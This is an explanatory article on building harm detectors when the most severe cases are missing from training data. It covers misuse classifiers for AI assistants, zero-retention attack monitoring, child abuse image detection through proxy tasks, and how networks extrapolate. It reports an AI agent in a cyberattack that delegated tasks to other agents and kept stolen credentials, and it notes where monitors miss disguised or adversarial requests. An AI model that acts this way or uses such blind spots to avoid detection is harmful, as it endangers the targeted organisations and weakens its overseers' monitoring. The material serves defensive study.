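# Training detectors without the worst cases: do they still recognise rare, severe events?

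## What does it mean to train a detector without the worst cases?

A detector is a model that gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Examples include spam filters and systems that look for abuse images, destructive storms or dangerous requests to an AI system. Most detectors learn from past examples, but the most important examples are often missing. Severe events are rare, the law forbids keeping records of some of them, and researchers sometimes set them aside for testing. The detector then learns from mild cases, which are harmful events that do little damage and are common enough to train on. Its operators still need it to catch severe cases, the most harmful events, where a miss does the most damage.

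Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and wants to flag dangerous requests before the assistant answers them. Such detectors are in use. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes "misuse classifiers", which look for harmful intent, such as a request for help making a bioweapon, so that the operator can block the response. The company has 400,000 past requests, of which its reviewers labelled 396,000 harmless and 4,000 harmful. Of the harmful requests, 3,980 are mild, such as asking for help getting past a shop's age check, and 20 are severe, because the help requested could get many people killed.

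### From labelled examples to an alarm

During training, the model takes a request and outputs a score between 0 and 1. An algorithm compares the score with the reviewer's label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that harmful requests score higher and harmless ones lower. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes down a rule for what makes a request dangerous, and the model may learn any pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, including accidental patterns.

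The company then has to choose a threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but with 0.95 only the first does. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one class is much rarer than the other or when one kind of mistake is more serious.

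To see how well the detector works, the company needs scores for requests that the model did not train on. It can split the archive into ten parts, train on nine, score the tenth, and rotate until every request has a score. Suppose this is the result:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3,600 | 7,920 | 11,520 |
| No alarm | 400 | 388,080 | 388,480 |
| Total | 4,000 | 396,000 | 400,000 |

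Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, here 3,600 of 4,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, here 7,920 of 396,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 3,600 of 11,520, or about 31%. Precision is this low, despite the low false positive rate, because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is only 1%. A low base rate also makes accuracy a poor guide. As Google points out, a useless model that always predicts the negative class is still right 99% of the time when the positive class makes up 1% of cases.

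Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. Google's *Classification* defines the AUC as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

These figures don't show how many of the twenty severe requests the detector caught. All twenty could be among the 400 misses, and catching them would have raised recall only from 90% to 90.5%. They would barely affect the AUC either. A detector with an AUC of 0.98 on the mild requests and 0.5, which is chance level, on the severe ones would have an overall AUC of about 0.978. The company has to compute recall on the severe requests separately. To find out whether mild examples alone would have been enough, it needs a severity holdout, in which the developers remove all cases above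 a set severity from the training data and use them only for testing.

### Why missing cases are a hard form of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents pose no special problem, since the same process generated them. Requests from ordinary users, with their slang and short sentences, are out of distribution.

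Let $x$ be the input (the text of a request) and $y$ its label (harmful or harmless). The data follow a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which can change in three ways that matter here.

The inputs can change while the right label for any given input stays the same. For example, users of the assistant might start writing in a language that rarely appears in the archive.

The share of harmful cases can also change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the disease produces the same symptoms as before but more people have it, so a patient with those symptoms is more likely to be ill. Similarly, if the company received a wave of harmful requests, each alarm would be more likely to be real, even if the requests looked the same as last year's.

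Finally, the relation between input and label can change. The same survey gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that radiologists used to label as bacterial pneumonia but might label as COVID-19 after 2020. Similarly, a question about a chemical might be harmless until somebody discovers a harmful use for it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest form of shift, because the change comes from outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

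Real datasets tend to differ in several ways at once, and a detector trained on one can perform much worse on another. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), a detector of harmful content in combined images and text had a macro-F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over classes) of 80.8% on its own dataset. It scored 47.3% and 49.8% on two other datasets of harmful content, which is roughly what guessing achieves when the classes are balanced.

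Removing the severe cases is an extreme change to the inputs. A rare language still has some examples in the archive, but once the company deletes its twenty severe requests, the model has none from the region where the most important test cases lie. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines this difference in terms of *support*, the set of cases with a probability above zero. Problems arise when the test data's support includes cases outside the training data's support.

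The standard repair for distribution shift shows why. Importance weighting multiplies each training case's loss (the penalty for a wrong or hesitant score) by $p_{\text{use}}/p_{\text{train}}$, the ratio of how common the case is in use to how common it is in training. If severe requests are ten times as common in use as in the archive, each severe example counts ten times. The quantity that the developers want to make small is the expected loss in use,

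$$R = \sum_{\text{all cases}} p_{\text{use}} \cdot \text{loss},$$

and the quantity that they can compute from training data is

$$J = \sum_{\text{cases in training}} p_{\text{train}} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{use}}}{p_{\text{train}}} \cdot \text{loss}.$$

The $p_{\text{train}}$ cancels, so $J$ equals $R$ if training covers every kind of case that occurs in use. Otherwise, the second sum omits the uncovered cases, and reweighting can't restore them because there are no training examples to weight. Fang and colleagues prove that $J$ is then smaller than $R$ for every possible classifier, provided the loss is always above zero. A developer who reweights mild cases will therefore underestimate the risk by exactly the loss that the missing severe cases contribute to $R$.

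A detector trained without the worst cases may still recognise them. Fang and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with red and blue points in a grid of four squares, where the training data covered only the two squares on the left. The reweighted model did well on all four squares in one version of the task but failed completely in the other. Their improved method succeeded in both, but it used one labelled point from each missing square, and a company that has deleted its severe requests has no such examples.

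Prediction outside the range of the training data is usually called extrapolation. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) shows a conventional neural network that is accurate inside that range and fails beyond it. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, describes predictions beyond the range as often both unrealistic and overconfident, so an operator may see no difference between a low score on a severe request and a low score on a recipe. Arjovsky calls out-of-distribution generalisation "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". Training a detector on mild cases relies on the assumption that severe ones carry the same signs of harm, perhaps more strongly, which may be false. If most of the technical, polite requests in the archive come from harmless professionals, the model may learn to treat a technical, polite tone as a sign of safety,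 and some of the worst requests could well have that tone.

### Few, never seen, or removed

People describe quite different situations by saying that a detector "has no severe cases".

The company's archive contains few severe cases, but twenty examples are enough to put the severe region inside the support of the training data, so reweighting is at least possible. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets of images, text and medical records, and measured accuracy on the group that each model handled worst. They tried rebalancing the last part of the network, which makes the decision, so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. This raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points when the problem was a rare class, but lowered it by 0.4 points when the test data contained groups that were absent from training.

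The twenty severe requests don't fit either result neatly. They are a rare kind of case within the harmful class, and the 3,980 mild requests can easily outweigh them in training. For rare kinds within a class, Yang and colleagues found no gain from rebalancing the part of the model that makes the decision, and a gain of 1.1 points from rebalancing the features that feed it. Their groups were based on things like photo backgrounds, so the numbers apply only loosely to severity, but they still give reason to doubt that a handful of severe examples is enough. The company might do better to give severe requests their own label, which would make its problem more like the rare-class case.

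In other fields, nobody has recorded the severe event, and it may never have occurred. Developers then have no examples to reweight or use for testing, so their knowledge of the event has to come from elsewhere. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025) proposes a method for this situation. During training, the method forces the model to agree with known statistics of a quantity that indicates how extreme an event is. For example, an engineer may know roughly how often waves should exceed a given height without having a record of a wave that high.

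Lastly, somebody may have removed the severe cases on purpose. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) is an example, although its model generates storms and does not detect them. The researchers set a threshold for the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey. They still had the records, so they could compare the model's output with the real storms. A developer who leaves cases out for legal or safety reasons may be unable to make that comparison.

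A training set may lack a type of event because it has never happened or because developers removed the examples. The detector has no examples to learn from in either case, but developers can테스트 it afterwards on the examples they removed. The results are evidence about events that have never happened only to the extent that those events resemble the withheld ones.

### Severe is not the same as hard to spot

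Some of the most severe requests are easier to detect than milder ones. Even a crude filter might catch someone asking the assistant, in plain words, how to poison a city's water, but it can miss a mild fraud hidden in a polite story.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) scores severity and disguise separately in a benchmark of 3,801 image-text pairs for testing AI models. Its severity scale runs from 0 to 10, with 1 to 3 for minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 for irreversible harm that kills nobody, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic outcomes. A second scale grades how well the text and image hide the intent. The same intent appears in explicit, euphemistic and outwardly innocent wording with the same severity score, so severity and disguise are independent by design. In real traffic the two may well go together, since people who plan something grave have more reason to hide it.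 A severity holdout that contains only blatant requests would reveal little about whether a detector catches those people.

### Recognising harm and grading it

Recognising that a case is harmful and estimating how bad it is are separate tasks, and commercial filters handle them in different ways. Google's *Safety settings*, for developers who use its Gemini models, describes a filter that blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the second more severe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the company's cloud version scores probability and severity separately, and content can be low on one and high on the other. Microsoft sorts content into four severity levels, from safe to high. The grading scale in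 *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, combines the two, because an answer counts as "high" if the worst possible harm is severe or if a moderate harm is very likely.

A detector can succeed at recognition but fail at grading severity. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports on a competition in which teams used satellite images to classify buildings as intact, damaged or destroyed. One team's average precision (a measure from 0 to 1) was 0.354 on intact buildings and 0.409 on destroyed ones, but only 0.038 on damaged ones. The boundary between grades also moves from one disaster to the next. When the team held out whole disasters for testing, recognition of damaged buildings fell almost to zero, and on the competition's final test, which used disasters new to the models, the ranking of the classes reversed.

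If no training example is graded "severe", a model that has to choose among fixed grades cannot learn to use that grade. It may still recognise a severe request as harmful, which is enough to block it. Developers also use the grades to choose which cases to remove for a severity holdout. If a reviewer marks a severe request as mild, it stays in the training data, and the holdout is less strict than it looks.

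### What removal buys and what it may cost

Leaving out its twenty severe requests might let the company stay within the law, avoid storing instructions that a thief could use, protect the people mentioned in the requests, or keep a test set that the model wasn't trained on. But the detector may then miss more of the severe requests, where a miss does the most harm. Suppose that missing a mild request does one unit of harm and missing a severe one does a thousand. The 400 misses in the table do 400 units of harm if all of them are mild, and 20,380 if they include the twenty severe requests. Recall is 90% in both cases. How many of the twenty the detector misses depends largely on how much it can learn about them from the other 3,980.

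## Why are the worst cases left out, and how are child abuse image detectors built without them?

The company in the example had a choice about its twenty severe requests. Many developers have no choice, because a law, a contract or the danger of the material keeps the worst cases away from them. Others accidentally lose severe cases while cleaning their data.

### Why developers leave severe cases out

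Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example of a legal barrier. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*, note that such images are illegal to possess and that only authorised agencies can obtain them. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, report that the UK government forbids training models on its Child Abuse Image Database, even when law enforcement staff handle the data. Coelho and colleagues worry mainly about leaks, because people can often reconstruct training data from a trained model. Anyone with a copy of an abuse image detector might therefore be able to partly recover the images it was trained on.

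Instructions for making chemical or biological weapons are dangerous in themselves. A correct and detailed set might be the most informative training example for a detector of such requests, but a developer who collects many of them creates a target for theft. It is safer to train on questions that stop well short of usable detail, which means training on mild cases. Some developers also filter hazardous text of this kind out of the data used in the underlying language model's initial training.

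Promises to customers close off another source of examples. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in June 2026 that it would keep all customer data from its most powerful models for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each request separately was not enough because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's threat reports, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models whose maker kept their data.

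Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026, is Anthropic's answer to them. The customer stores its prompts and the model's responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. According to Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software periodically scans these records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer decides what to do, and Anthropic has no access to the data behind the alert. Help Net Security adds that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that they are not used to train models or classifiers.

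The software could therefore correctly flag an attack on a bank without the attack becoming a training example. Anthropic's developers also cannot read the transcript of an attack that the software missed to work out what was unusual about it. Customers can still volunteer their data, since Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows training on retained data if the customer expressly agrees. The restriction covers mild and severe cases alike, but it applies to the company's most capable models, which probably attract the most capable attackers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, a system then in testing that sends the company a narrow safety signal without exposing the prompts or responses.

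Labelling can also harm the people who do it, because they have to look at each example. Coelho and colleagues cite a mental health crisis in the police units that investigate child sexual abuse, and advise against asking officers to label more images for training. To avoid adding to the officers' burden, they ran their experiments on real abuse images only once, with a model they had already chosen using public data.

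Severe cases can also disappear without anyone intending to remove them. Analysts often delete readings far outside the usual range because many of these are faults. Suppose a rain gauge rarely records more than 20 millimetres in an hour and one day records 140. A cleaning rule that drops extreme values will delete the reading whether the cause was a broken gauge or a cloudburst. A flood detector trained on the cleaned record then has no example of the rain it most needs to recognise, and its developers may not know that any is missing.

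Finally, some developers set severe cases aside for testing. The Brazilian Federal Police built one of the few benchmarks of real abuse images for this purpose, and most published tests of proxy tasks on real material use it.

### Known images and new ones

There is far more abuse imagery than people can check by hand. According to Coelho and colleagues, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023, with more than 100 million image and video files.

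The most widely used tools don't learn from examples. Microsoft's PhotoDNA converts an image into a string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that reviewers have already identified as abuse. A platform can run this comparison without holding any abuse images. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method only finds images that have already been identified. To catch new images automatically, developers need a detector that classifies images by their content, but most of them are not allowed to hold any abuse images to train it on.

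### Proxy tasks

Most researchers in this field solved the problem in roughly the same way, by training models on a substitute task that requires no abuse images. Coelho and colleagues call this a proxy task. By their definition, it starts from a sub-task of recognising abuse for which public data exist, such as estimating a person's age or detecting nudity. Developers then add the restrictions of the real setting: few labelled examples, modest police hardware, as little contact as possible between the model and the real images, and a large distribution shift between public photographs and seized ones.

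The developers split the severe case into parts that occur separately in lawful data, and hope that a model trained on the parts will be useful when they occur together. This is somewhat different from training on mild cases, because an empty bedroom or a lawful picture of an adult is not a less severe form of child abuse.

Coelho and colleagues propose a five-step protocol. First, police officers explain what they look for in an image and what limits they work under, and the researchers study what is known about the data without seeing it. Second, the researchers define the proxy task, choosing public datasets and a way of scoring. Third, they measure how well existing methods do on that task, and fourth, they try to design a better one. Police run the model on real abuse images only in the fifth step, on their own hardware. The results feed back into the first step and may lead the researchers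 to choose a different proxy.

In their own trial of the protocol, the researchers tested whether a model could recognise types of room. Earlier interviews with investigators had found that the surroundings and objects in a picture can give clues, and that nudity alone does not make an image indecent. Abuse images seldom show public places, so a model that recognises indoor scenes might help. The team took a model already trained on a large general image collection and trained it further on public photographs of 268 kinds of scene, leaving out the eight room types they planned to test it on.

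The model had to handle those eight types without any further training. It converts an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and training moves images of the same kind of scene towards similar lists. To introduce a new room type $k$, the user supplies five labelled reference images $x_{k,1}, \dots, x_{k,5}$ and averages their lists:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f(x_{k,i}).$$

The model then assigns a new image to the room type whose average $c_k$ is most similar to $f(x)$. The reference images don't change the model's internal numbers, so a copy of the model will contain nothing from them. They can therefore be real abuse images that never leave a police computer.

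The model chose the correct room type from eight options 73.5% of the time on public photographs. A Brazilian Federal Police officer then labelled the room types in 374 images drawn at random from an internal collection of 4,592. The team and the police tested the model on these images, on the whole collection, and on RCPD, the police benchmark of just over 2,000 images.

| What the model had to identify | Test images | Source of the reference images | Score |
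|---|---|---|---|
| Room type | 374 police images | Police images | 63.4% accuracy |
| Room type | The same 374 | Public photographs | 43.4% balanced accuracy |
| One of six kinds of content, including abuse, suspected abuse and adult pornography | 4,592 police images | Police images | 50.8% accuracy |
| Abuse or not | RCPD | RCPD | 65.4% accuracy |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class, so common classes don't dominate it. The two scores for room type therefore aren't quite comparable, but the choice of measure is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. For the higher score, the model needed only thirty real images, five for each of the six room types that occurred. Even the lower score beat the 36.7% of an earlier model trained on public photographs of the same room types.

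Knowing the room was of limited help in recognising abuse. On the collection of 4,592, the model often confused abuse, suspected abuse and adult pornography with one another. Merging the four categories other than abuse and suspected abuse raised balanced accuracy to only 53.4%.

The model's accuracy on RCPD was 65.4%, where guessing would have scored 50%. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) lists its recall there as 91%. Each round of the test used equal numbers of abuse images and other images, so the accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of other images that the model correctly passed. That share must have been about 40%, which gives a false positive rate of about 60%. Coelho and colleagues suspect that many of the false alarms were images with nudity or partial nudity that did not show abuse. An officer might use such a model to decide which seized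 files to open first, but it would be useless on its own on a photo-sharing site, where almost every image is harmless.

### Seven models together

Coelho and colleagues expected police to combine room recognition with other proxy models, each covering one aspect of an image. In June 2026, Ernesto and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, reported testing this idea on RCPD.

The researchers took seven existing models. Two recognised scenes, including the room model from the earlier work, and the others dealt with nudity, body pose, objects, skin tone, and age together with perceived gender. Each model converted an image into numbers, and the researchers trained a small classifier on the combined numbers. The classifier consisted of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Law enforcement staff handled all the images.

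The design limits contact with real abuse images but does not avoid it. The team used seven large models that had already been trained on other data, and did not train them further on RCPD. The small classifier was trained on numbers extracted from real abuse images, and it is the only part of the system that the team cannot distribute.

The best combination of models reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9% on the validation images, which the researchers used to choose between combinations. On a separate fifth of the dataset, held back for the final test, it reached 87.0%, with a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 82.9%. The lower figure is the better guide because the team tried all 127 combinations of one or more of the seven models, and the best validation score among that many is usually partly due to luck.

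The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model unrelated to the proxy tasks. This classifier had slightly lower balanced accuracy (86.1%) and lower precision (77.5%), but higher recall (86.5%). The difference in recall amounts to about four abuse images in a test set of this size. The main advantage of the proxies is that police can see which aspect of an image led to an alarm. There is little evidence that the proxies catch more abuse than a good general model.

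The nudity model did most of the work. Alone, it reached 90.5% on the validation images, while the age and gender model reached 59.4% at best, not far above guessing. This is odd for a detector of *child* abuse images, and the make-up of RCPD goes a long way towards explaining it. The dataset has 2,138 images: 836 of abuse, 286 of adult pornography, 508 harmless pictures of people, and 508 harmless pictures without people. Imagine a filter that detects nudity perfectly and ignores age. It would flag all the abuse images and all the adult pornography and, if the harmless pictures contain no nudity, nothing else. Its recall would be 100% and its false positive rate 286 out of 1,302, or 22%. The balanced accuracy would be

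$$\frac{100\% + 78\%}{2} = 89\%.$$

A filter that cannot distinguish children from adults would therefore score about as well on RCPD as the best combination of seven models. On a site with a hundred lawful adult images for every abuse image, that filter would raise a hundred false alarms for every correct one. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of the dataset may favour nudity detection. Their scores are good evidence that the system can separate abuse images from ordinary pictures, but weaker evidence that it can separate them from adult pornography.

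### Training on the real images

Some organisations do have lawful access. NASK, a Polish research institute, works with Dyżurnet, a public agency whose experts collect and classify illegal content, mostly from reports by internet users. Gutfeter and colleagues at NASK trained detectors on this material without looking at it. They sent their programs to an isolated server and received only aggregated results.

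Their detectors judged only whether an image was sexually explicit, leaving the age of the people in it to a separate model. The main dataset had 7,688 images, of which 4,918 were explicit. Almost half of the other 2,770 contained nudity or mild erotic content, which made them difficult to tell apart from the explicit ones. In repeated tests on images held out of training, their best basic model classified 89.57% correctly.

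The researchers also trained the model on lawful public data alone, using a collection of adult pornography and a collection of everyday photographs. Its accuracy on the hotline's images fell to 70.99%. That is only about 7 percentage points better than labelling every image "explicit", since 64% of them are.

This is the most direct comparison between a proxy and the real material, because the architecture and the test images stayed the same. It may still exaggerate the weakness of proxies, because the pornography collection consisted of video frames, many of them redundant, and its makers defined explicit content differently. A better public dataset might have closed part of the gap. However, training on the public data first and the hotline's images afterwards gave an accuracy of 87.45%, about two points lower than training on the hotline's images alone. This gives some support to the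 view that adult pornography is itself a poor substitute.

The hotline's images included few everyday scenes, and the model trained only on them wrongly flagged some photographs of people eating or of a room with a bed. The researchers eliminated these false alarms by adding everyday photographs from public data to the training set, but public data could not replace the abuse images in this experiment.

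The researchers divided explicit images into two categories and treated one as more serious. Even with access to real cases, their model put 74% of the more serious images in the correct category, compared with 79% of the less serious ones. Some of these errors confused the two explicit categories with each other, which would not prevent an alarm.

### What "a child" plus "sexual content" gets wrong

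Many systems split the task into two questions, whether an image shows a child and whether it is sexual. Developers can train a model for each question on lawful data and flag an image when both answers are yes. The pair misses an abuse image if either model does, so if each model is right on 90% of abuse images and their errors are unrelated, the pair will catch only 81%.

The errors may also cluster in particular kinds of image. The age model that Ernesto and colleagues used works from faces, so it contributes only zeros for the roughly 10% of RCPD images with no visible face. Gutfeter and colleagues found that more than 12% of the images in their more serious category did not show the body parts that a typical nudity detector looks for.

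A good score on RCPD is no evidence that a detector would recognise a 16-year-old victim. RCPD labels an image as abuse only if it shows a child aged up to 13, and a 16-year-old's age is much harder to judge from a picture.

In interviews that Coelho and colleagues draw on, investigators said that other pictures of the same victim, found with an image, can reveal more about it than nudity does. A detector that scores one picture at a time does not use this evidence.

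Checking for a child and for nudity also produces false alarms, because a family's photograph of a child in the bath contains both, as does a picture from a nudist beach. Gutfeter and colleagues found visible private body parts in more than 9% of the images that the hotline's experts had judged not to be sexual. False alarms may also be more common for pictures of girls than of boys. When a police expert examined how the nudity model in the Brazilian study grouped images, pictures of young girls in swimwear were closer to adult pornography than pictures of boys in swimwear were.

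Public training data can introduce their own distortions. Police told Coelho and colleagues that the children's bedrooms in the researchers' public photographs look like rooms from a magazine. A model trained on these photographs may do worse on images of poorer or badly lit homes.

### Reading file names

Pereira and colleagues, at Microsoft and Project VIC International, an organisation that works against child exploitation, trained a detector on file paths (the names of files and the folders that contain them) instead of images. This can work because offenders tend to use a particular vocabulary when naming files. Developers can store paths and train on them without the legal restrictions that apply to images, because a path is not a record of a crime.

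Project VIC supplied 1,010,000 labelled file paths from 55,312 storage systems. The best model, a neural network that reads up to 300 characters of each path, had recall and precision of 0.94. The researchers never put paths from the same storage system in both the training and test data, so the model could not succeed by memorising one person's habits.

Severe cases, here the paths of confirmed abuse material, made up only 33,901 (12%) of the 292,552 paths that counted as positive. Most of the rest were labelled "Child Exploitive/Age Difficult". A recall of 0.94 leaves about 17,000 positive paths undetected. In principle, all of these could be confirmed abuse material, and the detector would then be missing half of it. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the overall recall cannot rule it out, as with the company's twenty severe requests.

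Pereira and colleagues also ran the model on harmless paths collected from public web pages. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it flagged 3% of Windows paths but 24% of Linux paths. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduced these rates to 0.5% and 2%. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, only about 16% of alarms would be real if one file in a thousand were abuse material and recall stayed at 0.94 despite the higher threshold. Also, a file name that is just the number a camera assigned contains no information about what the file shows.

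Unlike the proxy models, this detector trained on severe cases, or at least on their labels. Somebody with lawful access first had to view and classify the files, so the method spares only the developers from contact with the images.

### How much contact is enough?

A model that has never trained on abuse images cannot leak them, so police forces can share it and other researchers can examine it. Training it also doesn't require officers to label thousands more images. Coelho and colleagues accept a weaker detector in return for these benefits, and they regard the legal barriers as necessary.

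Proxies still raise ethical problems. An age estimator has to learn from photographs of children, and a UNICEF report that Coelho and colleagues cite strongly recommends against collecting these online without proper consent. An offender could also use a freely available model to search large public datasets for abuse images.

Gutfeter and colleagues believe that models trained on adult pornography do not capture the whole problem, and the best evidence for this is the drop from 89.57% to 70.99% in their own results. In practice, their approach is closer to the Brazilian researchers' than this suggests. Both teams left the images in official custody, did not view the illegal ones, and tested on real material. Coelho and colleagues also discourage developers from judging a proxy model on public data alone. The two teams disagree about whether to use real images to build the detector as well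 as test it.

In the published results, detectors built without any real images are considerably less accurate, but limited use of real images may recover much of the lost accuracy. Thirty reference images raised the room model's accuracy from 43% to 63% without changing its weights, and the seven-model system needed real images only to train its small final classifier. Both approaches depend on a partnership with the police. A developer without one has no reference images or real test set, so cannot measure how many abuse images the detector misses.

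## When can a model learn severe cases from mild ones?

A detector trained on mild cases will catch severe ones if the pattern it has learned still holds for them. Ordinary training does little to ensure this, because it reduces the total error, and severe cases are too rare to affect the total much.

Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin (2018), in *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions*, show this by splitting a classifier's error in two. They combine the features of an input $x$ into a single size, written $\|x\|$, for example by adding them up. An input is extreme if its size exceeds a high threshold $t$. Then

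$$\text{total error} = P(\|x\|>t)\cdot(\text{error on extreme inputs}) + P(\|x\|\le t)\cdot(\text{error on other inputs}).$$

If 0.1% of cases are extreme, getting all of them wrong adds only 0.001 to the overall error rate. The company's twenty severe requests make up 0.005% of its archive, so missing all of them adds 0.00005. Correcting 21 false alarms would reduce the error rate more than catching all twenty severe requests. According to Jalalzai and colleagues, classifiers trained in the ordinary way generally perform very poorly in extreme regions.

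If the company deletes the severe requests from the training data, a detector that would flag all of them and one that would flag none have the same training error, provided they agree on every other request. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) notes more generally that a classifier's good overall performance does not guarantee good performance where training examples are scarce or outside the region the training points enclose.

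In this work, "extreme" means that the measurements are large. The most damaging storms usually produce large measurements, but the worst request in the company's archive may be short and polite.

### How models behave beyond their data

What a detector does with a case outside its training range depends on the type of model. Many detectors first compute a number called a logit, which can take any value, and then convert it into a probability:

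$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{logit}}}.$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Each family of models extends the logit differently to cases outside the training data, which amounts to an assumption about those cases.

| Model | Output beyond the training range | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Keeps rising or falling at the same rate | Each extra unit of a feature matters as much as the last |
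| Decision trees | Stays flat | Nothing changes beyond the last training example |
| ReLU network | Approaches a straight line in any one direction | The trend at the edge of the data continues |
| Network with bounded activations | Levels off | The effect of each feature runs out |

A decision tree applies a series of checks, such as whether a request contains more than three crude words. A request with thirty crude words gets the same results on these checks as one with four, so it gets the same score. A random forest averages many such trees and has the same limitation. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) trained a random forest and three other methods on 1,000 points from a function of two inputs, then tested the methods on inputs with a different average, a wider spread or a new correlation. The random forest had the largest errors in every test, and a variant that fits straight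 lines to nearby points did much better.

Those errors were in a predicted quantity, but a detector only has to put each case on the correct side of a threshold. If the worst mild cases score 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a severe case that also scores 0.9 will raise the alarm. A ceiling on the output is a bigger problem for a flood model, which has to predict how high the water will rise.

ReLU networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that these networks' predictions soon follow an almost perfectly straight line as inputs move beyond the training range in any direction from the origin. They proved this for an idealised two-layer network and observed it in ordinary networks of various sizes. Outside the training range, a ReLU network can therefore follow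 a straight-line trend, but not a quadratic or a square root.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared three kinds of network on the function $x^2$, training them on values of $x$ from −3 to 3 and testing them from −6 to 6. Above $x=3$, the ReLU network roughly followed the line $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in language models, stayed closest to the curve over the test range, but at $x=200$ it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

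These errors are bad for forecasting, but an alarm set to go off whenever $x^2$ exceeds 5 would still have worked with all three networks at $x=6$. A detector can still work when the slope is badly wrong, as long as the score doesn't turn back towards the threshold.

Many modern networks, including most language models, contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within fixed limits, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's experiments with small networks, a single layer made the output level off quickly, and its position hardly mattered. The output can still be wrong,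 because it may level off on the wrong side of the alarm threshold.

The examples so far have one or two inputs, so it is clear what "further out" means. Text and images have thousands of features, and an unusual case may differ from the training data in many of them at once. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, using eight datasets, most of them images and one text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without using the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data. In the networks that the researchers examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so fixed numbers inside the network largely determined the output.

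When the classes are about equally common, the network gives each class a similar probability for an unfamiliar input, which looks like caution. In a detector of rare harm, the same behaviour is dangerous. Only 1% of the company's archive is harmful, so a request unlike anything in the archive would get a score of around 0.01, the same as a typical harmless one. Kang and colleagues also found that the pattern failed for adversarial inputs, those designed to fool the network, and people with harmful aims have a reason to write such requests.

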